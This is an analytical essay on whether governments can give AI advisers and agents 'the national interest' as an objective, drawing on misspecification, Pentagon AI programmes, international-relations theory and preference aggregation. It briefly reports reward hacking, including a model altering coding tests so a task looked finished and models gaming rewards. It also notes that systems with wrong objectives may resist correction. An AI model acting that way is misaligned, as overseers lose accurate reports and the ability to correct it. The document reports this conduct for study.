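# Specifying the National Interest as an Objective for AI Advisers and Agents

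## What would it mean to give an AI the national interest as its objective?

The national interest is what is good for a state as a whole in its dealings with the outside world. People who work in foreign policy appeal to it constantly, but they disagree about what it includes and which parts should come first when they conflict. Security certainly counts and trade usually does, but people differ over whether the survival of a friendly government on another continent does.

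Governments now use AI systems to analyse intelligence, draft military plans and recommend courses of action, and they have begun to let these systems carry out some tasks alone. Such a system needs an objective to aim at, which can come from its training, from rules its developer wrote or from a user's instructions. Can a government make "the national interest" that objective, and what would result if it tried?

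The answer depends partly on the system's role. An AI adviser analyses and recommends, while people decide and act. An AI agent carries out a task itself through a series of actions. For example, it might query a database, send a message, look at the result and pick the next step. The same model can fill both roles. In either role, it works for a principal, the person or body on whose behalf it advises or acts.

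### A strait, a rival and three options

Suppose a rival state is harassing merchant ships in a strait. The government tells an AI to "protect the national interest" and gives it three options: escort the ships, strike the missile batteries along the rival's coast, or negotiate. An AI adviser would compare the three and recommend one to ministers. An AI agent might also carry out part of the chosen option, for example by rerouting the escorts every night.

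Either way, the AI needs to tell a better option from a worse one. If it searches among options for the one that scores best on its objective, it is an optimizer. An organisation can be one too, such as a planning staff that lists courses of action, scores them and presents the best one, though it works slowly. Optimizers vary widely in how hard they search. A chatbot that writes one answer to one question barely searches. A system that drafts five hundred variants of the three options, runs each through a simulation and keeps the best is searching hard. It will probably find plans that nobody in the ministry had thought of, which is the reason to use it.

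To compare the options, the system needs a number, or at least a ranking, but the national interest can't be measured directly. So somebody picks a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Suppose they pick the number of merchant ships that get through unharmed in the next thirty days. Escorts score fairly well. Negotiation scores badly, since talks would probably take longer than thirty days to change anything. Striking the batteries may well score highest. The count leaves out the people who die on the coast, the chance that the rival widens the war, the reaction of allies, and everything that happens after the thirty days.

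The staff can add those things to the score, but then they need weights, such as how many ships a one per cent higher chance of war is worth. Or they can use constraints, which rule an option out whatever it scores. If the score merely subtracts points for civilian deaths, a large enough gain in shipping will outweigh them, whereas no gain in shipping can override a constraint that bars any strike without the head of government's order. Some constraints go unstated because no competent officer would need telling, such as the rule against staging an attack on your own tanker to win allied support. A search that uses only the written objective will not account for them. The gap between an objective as stated and what its authors wanted is called misspecification.

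### How an objective gets into a model

By the time a minister's aide types "protect the national interest" into a prompt, the model already has tendencies from two earlier sources.

The earliest is reward during training. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic check or a human rater scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since late 2024 a growing share of the gains in AI capability has come from this second step, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The model acquires whatever tendencies scored well, and nobody has to give it a stated goal. Scores for mathematics and code can be quite good because a program can check the answer, but nobody has a program that checks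 foreign policy. The crisis in the strait happens once, its consequences run for years, and no one ever sees what the two rejected options would have done. A developer who wanted to train a model for such decisions would have to score it against a proxy, either simulated crises or expert opinion.

Leading developers also write specifications that set out whose instructions take priority and which limits always apply, and they train their models to follow them. CNAS argues that military work makes these specifications harder to write. Much work on alignment, which the paper defines as ensuring that AI systems pursue the objectives people intended, has tried to make models helpful, honest and harmless. A military model has to withhold information from people without clearance, help deceive an adversary and support the use of force, but only when authorised.

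In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the administration has called the US Department of Defense since 2025, insisted on models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. These terms change what the Pentagon may ask a model to do, but they don't by themselves change what the model learned in training. By September, the Pentagon was in a dispute with the developer Anthropic and was preparing to take all classified work off that company's models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

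The user's instructions come last. A government controls this part most directly, but an AI doesn't always follow its instructions. CNAS cites Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, which occasionally altered the tests on a coding task so that the task looked finished, even when instructed not to. The model was probably following a habit that training had rewarded instead of the instruction.

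### Two ways to end up with the wrong objective

If events in the strait go badly and investigators conclude that the AI was pursuing the wrong objective, it could have acquired that objective in two quite different ways.

The people who set an AI's objective may ask for the wrong thing. CNAS describes an experiment in which people watching through a camera gave feedback to train a robotic arm to grasp objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching, so they rewarded it. Because their feedback depended on how the grasp looked, the arm could earn rewards without grasping the object. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking.

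Or perhaps the objective was right but the system learned a different one, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The standard example comes from a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to run through obstacle courses in a video game and rewarded it for reaching a coin. The reward was correct, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same score, and no amount of training on those levels could separate them. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge.

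The two problems need very different fixes. Fixing the arm means changing how it is scored, by adding a second camera or a pressure sensor in the gripper. Rewriting the objective would not help with the coin, because the objective was already correct. That fix requires varying the training levels until going right no longer gets the reward.

Real cases are harder to classify. CNAS suggests that in national security the coin problem might appear as a system that was trained for tactical success and disregards strategic stability or the risk of escalation (an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict). That could happen, but if the reward never included stability, the system faithfully learned an objective that was wrong as stated, which is the arm's problem.

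Specifying the national interest raises the same problem as the arm did, and from here on we discuss objectives that their authors state wrongly or incompletely. Goal misgeneralization remains a serious difficulty for anyone who builds these systems, but you can only say a system has learned the wrong goal if you have the right one to compare it with. Everyone knew that the agent in the video game was supposed to fetch the coin, but nobody has yet specified the right goal for the strait.

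### Why a better system can do worse

Improving a tool usually gives better results, but CNAS argues that this can fail when a system has the wrong objective rather than too little ability. If a targeting system has learned to target the wrong things, improving it may only make it better at finding them.

CNAS adds that a system with a wrong objective can behave correctly throughout testing, because the intended and actual goals lead to the same actions under test conditions and diverge only in the field. It also warns that the errors accumulate. A merely unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, but one with a wrong objective keeps going in the same wrong direction and is more likely to resist correction.

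In the strait example, suppose the objective is to maximise safe passages over thirty days. A weak optimizer recommends a clumsy strike, which any colonel would reject. A strong optimizer finds a strike that satisfies every written constraint and gives forty pages of good reasons for it. The colonel would find much less to object to, even though the plan still ignores what happens after the thirty days.

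Stronger models may still pursue a wrong objective even though they understand people better. A current model could surely list most of what the thirty-day count leaves out, but it could still pursue the count if that is what its training rewarded. CNAS gives mixed evidence on whether more capable models behave worse. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, both from 2025, were large advances in ability and also gamed their rewards to a pronounced degree. Later models from both companies were even more capable and misbehaved less. Greater capability therefore doesn't reliably make a model's objectives better or worse. But if a wrong objective stays the same, a stronger search will tend to do more damage with it.

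### What governments were using in late 2026

In its January strategy, a memorandum to senior leaders and commanders, the Department of War told them to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment. CNAS found a definition in the lexicon of the Pentagon's AI office, which describes it as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values" but doesn't specify whose. Prioritizing speed could be right if a faster rival would do more harm than a misaligned model, but the memorandum doesn't estimate either risk. It requires vendors to make their latest models deployable within thirty days of public release, which leaves little time to find out what objective a new model is actually pursuing. It also sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.

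The most widespread result is GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025 and gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. It had Google's Gemini early on, and the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in late September a deputy under secretary, James Mazol, said 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and about half a million used it nearly every day. Roughly 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when the administration took office. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, attributes its higher figure to a top official. The two figures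 can't both be right if they use the same date and definition, because the number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the platform.

Most of this is probably office work. Harper describes tools for "back-office functions and other tasks", and a million people using AI to summarise documents is very different from an AI recommending a strike. But Mazol also said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. Staff have also built hundreds of thousands of their own agents in the platform's first six months, by the Department of War's count.

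The user numbers are themselves a proxy for better work. The strategy orders officials to measure AI usage and "mission impact", and makes those measures the main basis for deciding which AI projects get money. Usage is much easier to count than mission impact. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people pursue it as a target, so two million users may not mean two million people getting better work done.

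Thunderforge is closer to the strait example. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced this planning programme in March 2025, with Scale AI as the main contractor and Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as the first customers. The military wanted software that could draft operations plans, automatically wargame alternative courses of action and compare their advantages and risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). Such software would be an adviser that searches among possible plans. Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it first in a tabletop exercise that June, as Defense One reported in *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* described software agents that critique war plans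 and flag weaknesses human planners had missed, in a project still at an early stage.

How well it works is harder to establish. The circulating figure of 36 per cent faster planning appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an eBook that the vendor sponsors. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) credits the figure to independent tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and adds that the plans were at least as good as those of control groups, but it appears to be repeating the vendor's material. The speed claim may well be true, but the quality claim is more interesting because grading a plan requires deciding what a good plan achieves.

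Targeting has moved fastest. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, which lets an operator select a target that AI has detected in live video and compare ways to strike it by criteria such as time to strike, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In June 2026 the Pentagon went further with Agent Network, whose software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. It "does not autonomously select or strike targets", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. So although it is made up of software agents, it acts as an adviser on the decision to use force. The January strategy had described a broader range for the project, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain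 is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. One defence intelligence security official, who doesn't work on Agent Network, expects that governing all the agents now spreading through the department will be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*.

Other militaries are trying similar things, though their publicly known efforts are smaller. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway reported in *From Strategy to Code* (2025) that it ran its first AI-enabled wargame experiment in November 2025 to find out whether teams of people and language models were workable. According to CNAS, China's People's Liberation Army has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems.

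Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 as a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. Creating it requires an act of Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. An unmanned weapon isn't necessarily an AI agent, since a person may steer it the whole way, and the published parts of the plan don't settle how much the machines would decide. But an optimizer could work with one part of the mission statement, which is to deliver combat power "while winning the cost exchange". This roughly means making the enemy spend more on each engagement than the United States does. Accountants can measure that ratio, but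 it doesn't show whether the engagement was worth having.

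## Is the national interest definite enough to specify?

A government can give an AI the national interest as an objective only if someone can work out what that interest contains. Scholars of international relations have argued about this for most of a century, and an AI would look for quite different things depending on whose account it followed.

### What scholars have taken it to mean

Hans Morgenthau, who did much to establish the realist school in the United States, gave the most compact account. In his textbook *Politics Among Nations*, he assumed that statesmen think and act in terms of "interest defined as power". He applied this to American policy in a 1951 book. *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (Wolfers, 1952) summed up the interests Morgenthau named there as a position without rival in the Western Hemisphere and a balance of power in both Europe and Asia.

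On this account, the harassment in the strait matters if it shifts the balance of power between the state and its rival. Damage to a dozen ships probably wouldn't, while the loss of a navy's fuel supply might. An optimizer would then have only power to compare, but Morgenthau offered no way to add up its elements. These included national morale and the quality of diplomacy as well as industry and armed forces, and he thought that the content of both interest and power changed with the political and cultural setting.

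Miskel (2002), in *National Interests*, contrasted the realists with a broader school that also counts human rights and freedom from poverty and disease as national interests. Miskel, who worked at the US Naval War College, gave Woodrow Wilson and Lenin as examples of the broader school, since both used military power to spread values, though very different ones. The two schools gave opposite advice on Bosnia and Kosovo. Realists tended to see no important American interest there, because events in the Balkans barely affected the global distribution of military power. Supporters of intervention answered that the events were a direct affront to important values and that ignoring them would gradually weaken American influence elsewhere. Miskel suspected that they added the second argument to please the realists.

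*A Concert for Preserving Security and Promoting Freedom*, a set of precepts for American strategy, treats humanitarian concerns as part of the national interest, alongside political, economic and security concerns. In the strait case, that might mean counting the deaths along the rival's coast. But the precepts don't say how much weight each concern should get, so an AI could not use them to choose between the strike and the escorts.

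In *Defending the National Interest* (1978), Stephen Krasner tried to avoid the argument about content by inferring the national interest from what central decision-makers, chiefly the White House and the State Department, consistently prefer. Their preferences qualify if they concern the good of the whole society, not of one group, and if their order of importance persists over time. Krasner applied this test to decades of American policy on foreign raw materials such as oil and copper. He found that leaders had ranked broad political aims above secure supplies, and secure supplies above low prices.

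An optimizer needs such a ranking, and a later section considers whether an AI could learn its objective from past policy in this way. However, Krasner's method can't show that leaders were wrong. He thought that anti-communist ideology had led American leaders to use force, especially in Vietnam, with losses out of proportion to any material gain. By his test, stopping communism was still part of the national interest because leaders had pursued it consistently.

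Jutta Weldes argued in the 1990s that the national interest follows from the picture officials build of their own state, other states and the threats between them, and does not exist before that picture does. Her main case was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American officials described the Soviet missiles in Cuba as an aggressive intrusion into the Western Hemisphere, which made their removal an obvious national interest. Soviet and Cuban officials described the same missiles as protection for a small country that American-backed exiles had invaded the year before. An American who accepted that description might have concluded that the United States should simply promise to leave Cuba alone.

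"Harassing merchant ships" is also a description, and the rival would probably talk about inspecting vessels close to its shores. If Weldes is right, an AI that drafts the briefings helps create the interest it then serves, and nobody could check its recommendations against an interest that existed beforehand. Even if her view is only partly right, officials' descriptions affect which facts they put into the score, although facts such as a missile's range stay the same whatever officials call the missile.

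### Why "security" is not much clearer

A narrower objective, such as national security, may also be too vague on its own. Wolfers, a political scientist at Yale, examined the term "national security" when people were using it almost interchangeably with "national interest." He concluded that it does mean something, but that without specifications it causes too much confusion to guide policy.

He noticed that "national interest" gets much of its meaning from whatever people contrast it with. In the 1930s, critics suspected that American foreign policy served a few powerful business groups, so the phrase meant the nation as opposed to those groups. By the early 1950s, they worried more about idealists who put mankind first, so it meant the nation as opposed to the world. In both decades the phrase ruled out some policies but didn't help anyone choose among the rest.

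Wolfers defined security as the absence of threats to values that a nation has already acquired. A nation can have more or less of it, and each increase requires sacrifices, such as higher taxes or longer military service. At some point the extra security is no longer worth the sacrifice. Past that point, more effort can even make a nation less secure, because its neighbours can't reliably tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and arm in response. John Herz had named this the security dilemma.

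An AI that simply maximised security would be pursuing something no government wants. A good enough optimiser might foresee a rival's reaction and hold back, but only if it judged the rival correctly. Wolfers placed nations on a scale by their readiness to attack. At one end are states that will attack whenever they expect to win, and only strength stops them. At the other are states that no opportunity would tempt to attack, and a military build-up against them is the surest way to make them dangerous. Striking a rival's missile batteries might be sensible if it is the first kind of state and disastrous if it is the second. Statesmen never know for certain which kind they face. Better intelligence could narrow the uncertainty, but somebody would still have to decide whether to risk provoking a peaceful rival or failing to stop an aggressive one.

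### Baldwin's seven questions, applied to the strait

Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, developed Wolfers's specifications into seven questions. He also adjusted the definition of security to "a low probability of damage to acquired values", which covers earthquakes as well as armies. Under this definition, a building code improves security because it reduces the damage from an earthquake, even though it doesn't make one less likely.

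The first two questions, whose security and which values, are enough to define what someone means by security. A planner who wants to compare policies also needs answers to the other five. Here is how a ministry might answer all seven for the strait.

| Baldwin's question | A possible answer | A choice that analysis can't make |
|---|---|---|
| Security for whom? | Ships under the state's own flag | Whether allied ships, or people on the rival's coast, count too |
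| For which values? | Crews' lives and the flow of oil | Whether free passage matters in itself, even if paying a toll would be cheaper |
| How much? | 98 of every 100 ships arrive unharmed | Whether 98 is enough |
| From what threats? | Missiles, mines and boarding parties | Whether a toll is a threat or just an expense |
| By what means? | Naval escorts | Whether strikes on the coast are acceptable |
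| At what cost? | Two fewer warships in another region | How much extra risk of war a safe passage is worth |
| In what time period? | The next thirty days | Whether to accept more danger this month for less danger in ten years |

Analysts can help a great deal with the middle column by estimating how many ships each option would save, what the escorts would cost and how the rival might respond. The right-hand column contains political choices that shipping data cannot settle, such as whether a foreign sailor's life should count as much as a citizen's.

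People can easily make these choices without noticing. An analyst might type "30 days" into a spreadsheet because the navy reports monthly, and so settle a question that ministers would have debated at length.

Baldwin was more optimistic about some of these questions. Barry Buzan had called the question of how much security is enough "objectively unanswerable." Baldwin replied that economists have long addressed such questions when they allocate scarce resources among competing ends. He pointed out that a glass of water is worth far more to someone stranded in a desert than to someone drowning in a lake, and that security works similarly. A rational government should keep spending on security only while the next bit of it is worth more than whatever else the money could buy.

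This is a good correction to the view that security always comes first. It also undermines the common shortcut of labelling some interests "vital" and defending them whatever the sacrifice. Baldwin objected that sacrifices always matter, and that defining an interest as important prejudges the comparison the planner is trying to make. But his rule requires the same weights as any score for the strait. Market prices can help value the warships, but there is no market price for a one per cent chance of war. Somebody with the authority to do so has to set that value before analysts can work out where to stop.

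In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that they are so bound up with values that no argument or evidence could establish one correct use. If security is such a concept, trying to specify it would be pointless. Baldwin also considered this possibility, but doubted it for two reasons. An essentially contested concept must signify a valued achievement, as "champion" does in sport, but on Wolfers's view a more secure state isn't necessarily a better one, just as a larger state isn't. There must also be real argument between people who use the concept differently, and Baldwin found that security scholars had mostly not bothered to define it. He thought "confused or inadequately explicated" was a better diagnosis.

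That is encouraging, because confusion can be cleared up. But two ministers could agree on what Baldwin's seven questions mean and still answer every one differently. His first reason is also weaker for the national interest than for security. Saying that a policy is in the national interest normally means recommending it, so the phrase carries the kind of approval that Gallie had in mind. Baldwin also warned that if security expands to cover everything a state values, it becomes almost the same as the national interest and "virtually useless" for distinguishing one objective from another.

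### Why governments stay vague on purpose

Governments could have answered such questions in writing long ago, but they mostly haven't. Since 1986, American law has required presidents to report regularly on the country's national interests and how they plan to pursue them. Miskel read the public versions and found the definitions too broad for politicians to object to or for officials to use. He thought there were practical reasons for the breadth.

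A foreign policy usually needs the support of Congress, both parties and various outside groups. Miskel compared these coalitions to marriages of convenience, which are easier to arrange when nobody spells out the terms. In the strait, one party might support the escorts because they protect trade and another because they reassure an ally. If the government published a ranking that put trade above the ally, it could lose the second party's support, even though both parties wanted the escorts. Detailed wording also gives companies, relief organisations and lobbies something specific to oppose.

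A precise statement of national interests can also mislead an enemy. In a speech in January 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defence perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded that June. Miskel called this the "most infamous example" of a specific definition with unintended consequences, but historians still argue about how much the speech affected the decision to invade.

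Taiwan is the best-known current case. American governments have generally avoided saying whether they would fight for the island, partly so that Beijing can't assume they would stay out and Taipei can't assume they would defend it. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) continues this practice. It makes deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority and restates that the United States "does not support any unilateral change to the status quo", but leaves open what the country would do if deterrence failed.

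Miskel doubted that vagueness is safer. He suggested that American uncertainty about its interests in the former Yugoslavia may have emboldened Slobodan Milosevic, and that people in Rwanda probably took platitudes about human rights as a sign of indifference to genocide. He presented both claims as conjectures, and they are about as hard to prove as the story about Korea.

Miskel's domestic argument is more convincing. He argued that coalitions formed around vague terms tend to be shallow, and that they fall apart when a policy becomes expensive. Open debates early in the Cold War, he wrote, produced decades of support for containing the Soviet Union, and another around 1980 produced years of higher defence spending. Even Woodrow Wilson's failed campaign to take the United States into the League of Nations settled policy for almost two decades, though not the way Wilson wanted. Miskel chose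 these cases because they fit his argument, and he didn't count the debates that settled nothing. Still, his examples show that a government can sometimes be explicit and keep its support.

The 1986 law also required a classified version of each report, which suggests that a government could stay vague in public and be precise with its own staff, including its AI systems. That might prevent another Korea, provided that the document doesn't leak and an AI agent doesn't reveal the secret by how it acts. It wouldn't do much for the coalition, because the partners would object to the ranking as soon as they saw it, and it wouldn't help at all where the president hasn't decided.

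### Two American definitions, twenty-five years apart

The Clinton White House's *National Security Strategy 2000* (2000) sorted national interests into three classes. Vital interests were "directly connected to the survival, safety, and vitality of our nation". They included the territory of the United States and its allies, the safety of citizens and the economic well-being of society. The administration promised to do whatever it must to defend them. Important interests affected the well-being of the country or the world, but not the country's survival. The third class covered humanitarian and longer-term interests, such as halting gross violations of human rights and supporting new democracies.

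This at least gives an order of priority, but anyone specifying the national interest would struggle to place the strait in it. The White House counted protecting energy and other critical systems from disruption "intended to cripple their operation" as vital, while disruptions that "destabilize but do not cripple" the economy were only important. Economists could estimate how much a closure would cost, but not the point at which a destabilised economy becomes a crippled one. Miskel dismissed several of these definitions as catchphrases.

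The Trump administration agreed with him about its predecessors. In its strategy, which it released in December 2025, the White House accused earlier administrations of "vague platitudes" and of stretching the national interest until almost nothing fell outside it. It named five "core, vital national interests" of its own:

- a Western Hemisphere stable enough to discourage mass migration and free of hostile foreign control
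- an end to the damage foreigners do to the American economy, together with free navigation in all crucial sea lanes
- a free and secure Europe that recovers its "civilizational self-confidence"
- a Middle East whose oil, gas and shipping chokepoints no adversary dominates
- a world that runs on American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing

Spreading democracy and human rights, one of the three main goals in 2000, is not on this list. The later document instead favours good relations with other countries "without imposing on them democratic or other social change". The two administrations also contradict each other on climate policy. President Clinton wrote that cutting emissions through the Kyoto protocol was vital to protecting the country, while the Trump administration rejected "Net Zero" as an ideology that threatens it. Averaging the official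 texts to find a stable national interest would mean averaging these opposing positions.

The newer list is more definite in some ways. For instance, in a regional chapter after the list, the White House says the United States will always have a core interest in keeping the Strait of Hormuz open, so nobody has to decide whether a closure would cripple the economy or only destabilise it. But the administration didn't rank its five interests, and it also used "core interest" for things outside the list, including a quick end to the fighting in Ukraine.

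The Middle East item also combines a goal with a limit. The United States should prevent an adversary from dominating the chokepoints "while avoiding the 'forever wars'" of the past, but the text doesn't indicate which takes priority if the two conflict. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The German Marshall Fund's *The US National Security Strategy Turns One* (2026) counts the war as one of the administration's departures from its strategy, and stresses that the White House chose it rather than simply reacting to a surprise. A supporter of the war could reply that it served the aim of keeping an adversary away from the chokepoints. If an AI could cite the same sentence for attacking and for holding back, that sentence doesn't specify an objective for the decision.

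### What a specifier could do with one sentence

Suppose someone in Washington had tried to specify the clearest available national interest, keeping the Strait of Hormuz open, as an objective for an AI. The events of 2026 show how far this would have succeeded.

Ordinary analysis would have removed some of the vagueness. In mid-June, President Trump was promising that the strait would be completely open by that Friday. gCaptain's *US at Odds With Allies Over How Easy It Is to Reopen Hormuz* (2026) reports that a senior American official said shipping might take up to two weeks to increase significantly and longer to return to pre-war levels. "Open" could mean that ships may legally pass or that they are actually passing in the usual numbers. A specifier can remove that ambiguity by defining it as, say, ninety per cent of pre-war daily traffic for four weeks running. According to gCaptain,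 Britain also said in March that Iran appeared to have laid mines, while the United States said Iran had not. A survey of the seabed could largely settle that factual disagreement.

In its 2025 strategy, the White House warned that a hostile power might impose tolls in the South China Sea, and said it wanted shipping lanes there free of them. June's interim agreement with Iran was supposed to keep Hormuz toll-free for sixty days, and oil executives had told the administration that tolls there would be untenable. But on 13 July, Trump said that the United States would charge ships for safe passage, according to WTOP News' *Trump says US will blockade Iran in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump Says Strait Of Hormuz Reopened Under US Protection* (2026) reported that he soon dropped a proposed twenty per cent reimbursement fee from the Gulf states in favour of trade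 and investment deals with them.

An AI with the June objective could not have worked out the July answer from shipping data. Whether a strait with an American toll counts as open, and who should pay to protect it, depends on what people want. The specifier should notice the question, take it to someone with the authority to answer it, and expect the answer to change.

Deliberate vagueness is harder to handle. The United States government has for decades left open how it would respond to an attack on Taiwan, which may help to keep the peace. A specifier could try to preserve this vagueness by telling an AI adviser to treat the question as undecided and to show how each plan would turn out whether or not the United States fights. That works as long as people read the results and choose. But a system that has to rank the plans itself needs an estimate of how likely the United States is to fight.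 If nobody supplies one, the software will still use some value, perhaps a default of zero, and the ranking will depend on an answer the government has avoided giving.

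## Whose version of the national interest should the system follow?

Somebody has to choose the weights in the score, and in most governments several people could claim the right to do so. If they disagree, an AI needs either a method for combining their views or a rule about whose view counts.

### Three ministries going in circles

Suppose three ministries rank the options for the strait like this.

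| Ministry | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Strike | Escort | Negotiate |
| Trade | Escort | Negotiate | Strike |
| Foreign affairs | Negotiate | Strike | Escort |

Each ranking is reasonable on its own. The defence ministry wants the batteries removed and expects little from talks. The trade ministry wants ships moving without a war that closes the strait. The foreign ministry wants a settlement, but if it can't get one, it prefers one short strike to months of escorts, during which any nervous captain could start a larger conflict.

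If they vote on two options at a time, every option loses to another by two votes to one. Defence and foreign affairs prefer the strike to escorts, defence and trade prefer escorts to negotiation, and trade and foreign affairs prefer negotiation to the strike. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described cycles like this in 1785.

Whoever chairs the meeting can get any result by choosing the order of the votes. If the ministries first decide between escorts and negotiation, escorts win and then lose to the strike. If they first decide between the strike and escorts, the strike wins and then loses to negotiation. Software that compares options in pairs and keeps the winner has the same flaw, so its recommendation could depend on the order in which somebody entered the options. An AI agent that reconsidered the question every night might recall the escorts to prepare a strike,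 drop the strike for talks, and then send the escorts out again, even though a majority of ministries supported each change.

Better intelligence might lead a ministry to change its ranking. But as long as the three rankings stand, there is no majority ranking for even a very capable AI to discover.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A cleverer voting rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to what any such rule can do. He considered rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings, over three or more options, into one consistent ranking for the group, and he asked for three modest conditions:

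- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two, so a third option can't reverse it.
- No one person's ranking always prevails, whatever the others want.

No rule that always produces a consistent ranking meets all three conditions. Majority voting on pairs meets them but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Awarding points for each place in a ranking always gives a consistent order, but adding or removing a third option can reverse the order of the other two. Using only the prime minister's ranking is consistent but ignores everyone else's. So anyone who combines several ministries' rankings into a single score has to give up either consistency or one of the conditions, and a contractor could easily make that choice in a line of code.

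Arrow proved only that no rule works for every possible set of rankings, and many sets cause no trouble. The cycle in the strait depends on the foreign ministry preferring a strike to escorts. If it instead preferred less force to more, ranking negotiation first, escorts second and a strike third, escorts would beat each of the other options by two votes to one. The economist Duncan Black had shown in the 1940s that majorities don't cycle when people can arrange the options along one line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Many foreign policy choices probably meet this condition.

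Arrow's proof also uses only rankings. If ministers could report how strongly they preferred each option, on a scale that meant the same thing for all of them, an AI could add up the numbers. Nobody has such a scale, and a minister who knows that the numbers will be added has good reason to exaggerate. Finally, a cycle among ministries doesn't make the options equally good, because if the strike would start a regional war, it's a terrible idea however the ministries vote.

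### Governments bargain more than they vote

Real ministries rarely submit tidy rankings. Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, *Essence of Decision* (1971), offers several ways to explain what governments do. One, usually called bureaucratic politics, treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, information and influence. The result may be nobody's first choice. In the strait, the ministries might settle on escorts with permission to fire at the batteries. The defence ministry could accept this as a step towards a strike, and the foreign ministry as a way to delay one. An AI that studied the decision afterwards might conclude that the government values armed escorts, even though no ministry did.

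Stephen Krasner, who inferred the national interest from what leaders consistently prefer, objected in 1972 that presidents choose their senior officials and can overrule them. He argued that bargaining among officials matters mainly when the president isn't paying attention. That seems right for a decision to strike a foreign coast. But no president follows the nightly rerouting of escorts, the kind of task a government might well hand to an AI agent.

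Robert Putnam added the public and the legislature in 1988, describing diplomacy as a two-level game in which leaders bargain with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the people at home who have to accept the result. He used the term "win-set" for the deals those people would accept. The value of "negotiate" to the government therefore depends partly on its own parliament. A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the rival that parliament would reject any toll. An AI adviser that knew only the minister's own ranking would misjudge both the risk of failure and the government's bargaining power.

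### What happens when training does the adding up

AI developers combine people's preferences routinely, often without thinking of it as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer fits a scoring model to many such choices and then trains the AI to produce answers that score well. The usual formula gives each option a single score u, and assumes that a rater picks option a over option b with probability

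e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a large gap means a near-certain choice. The formula has no place for who the rater was.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree, these fitted scores put the options in the same order as the Borda count, provided there is unlimited data and every pair is compared equally often. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Real training has limited data and uneven comparisons, so it will follow the Borda count only roughly.

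Suppose five officials rate the options for the strait. Three rank escort, strike, negotiate. Two rank strike, negotiate, escort. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one:

| Option | From the three officials | From the two officials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escort | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| Strike | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 |
| Negotiate | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |

The strike wins, although three of the five officials put escorts first. The formula, fitted to their choices, predicts that officials would pick the strike over escorts about 58 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of them would. Removing negotiation from the list makes escorts win by three points to two.

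You can defend the first result because nobody ranked the strike last, while two officials ranked escorts last, so the strike is arguably the broader compromise. It's much harder to defend a missile strike that depends on whether talks were on the list. If a planning system adds more versions of the talks, and the officials rank them all alongside the original, each new version gives the strike five more points and escorts only three.

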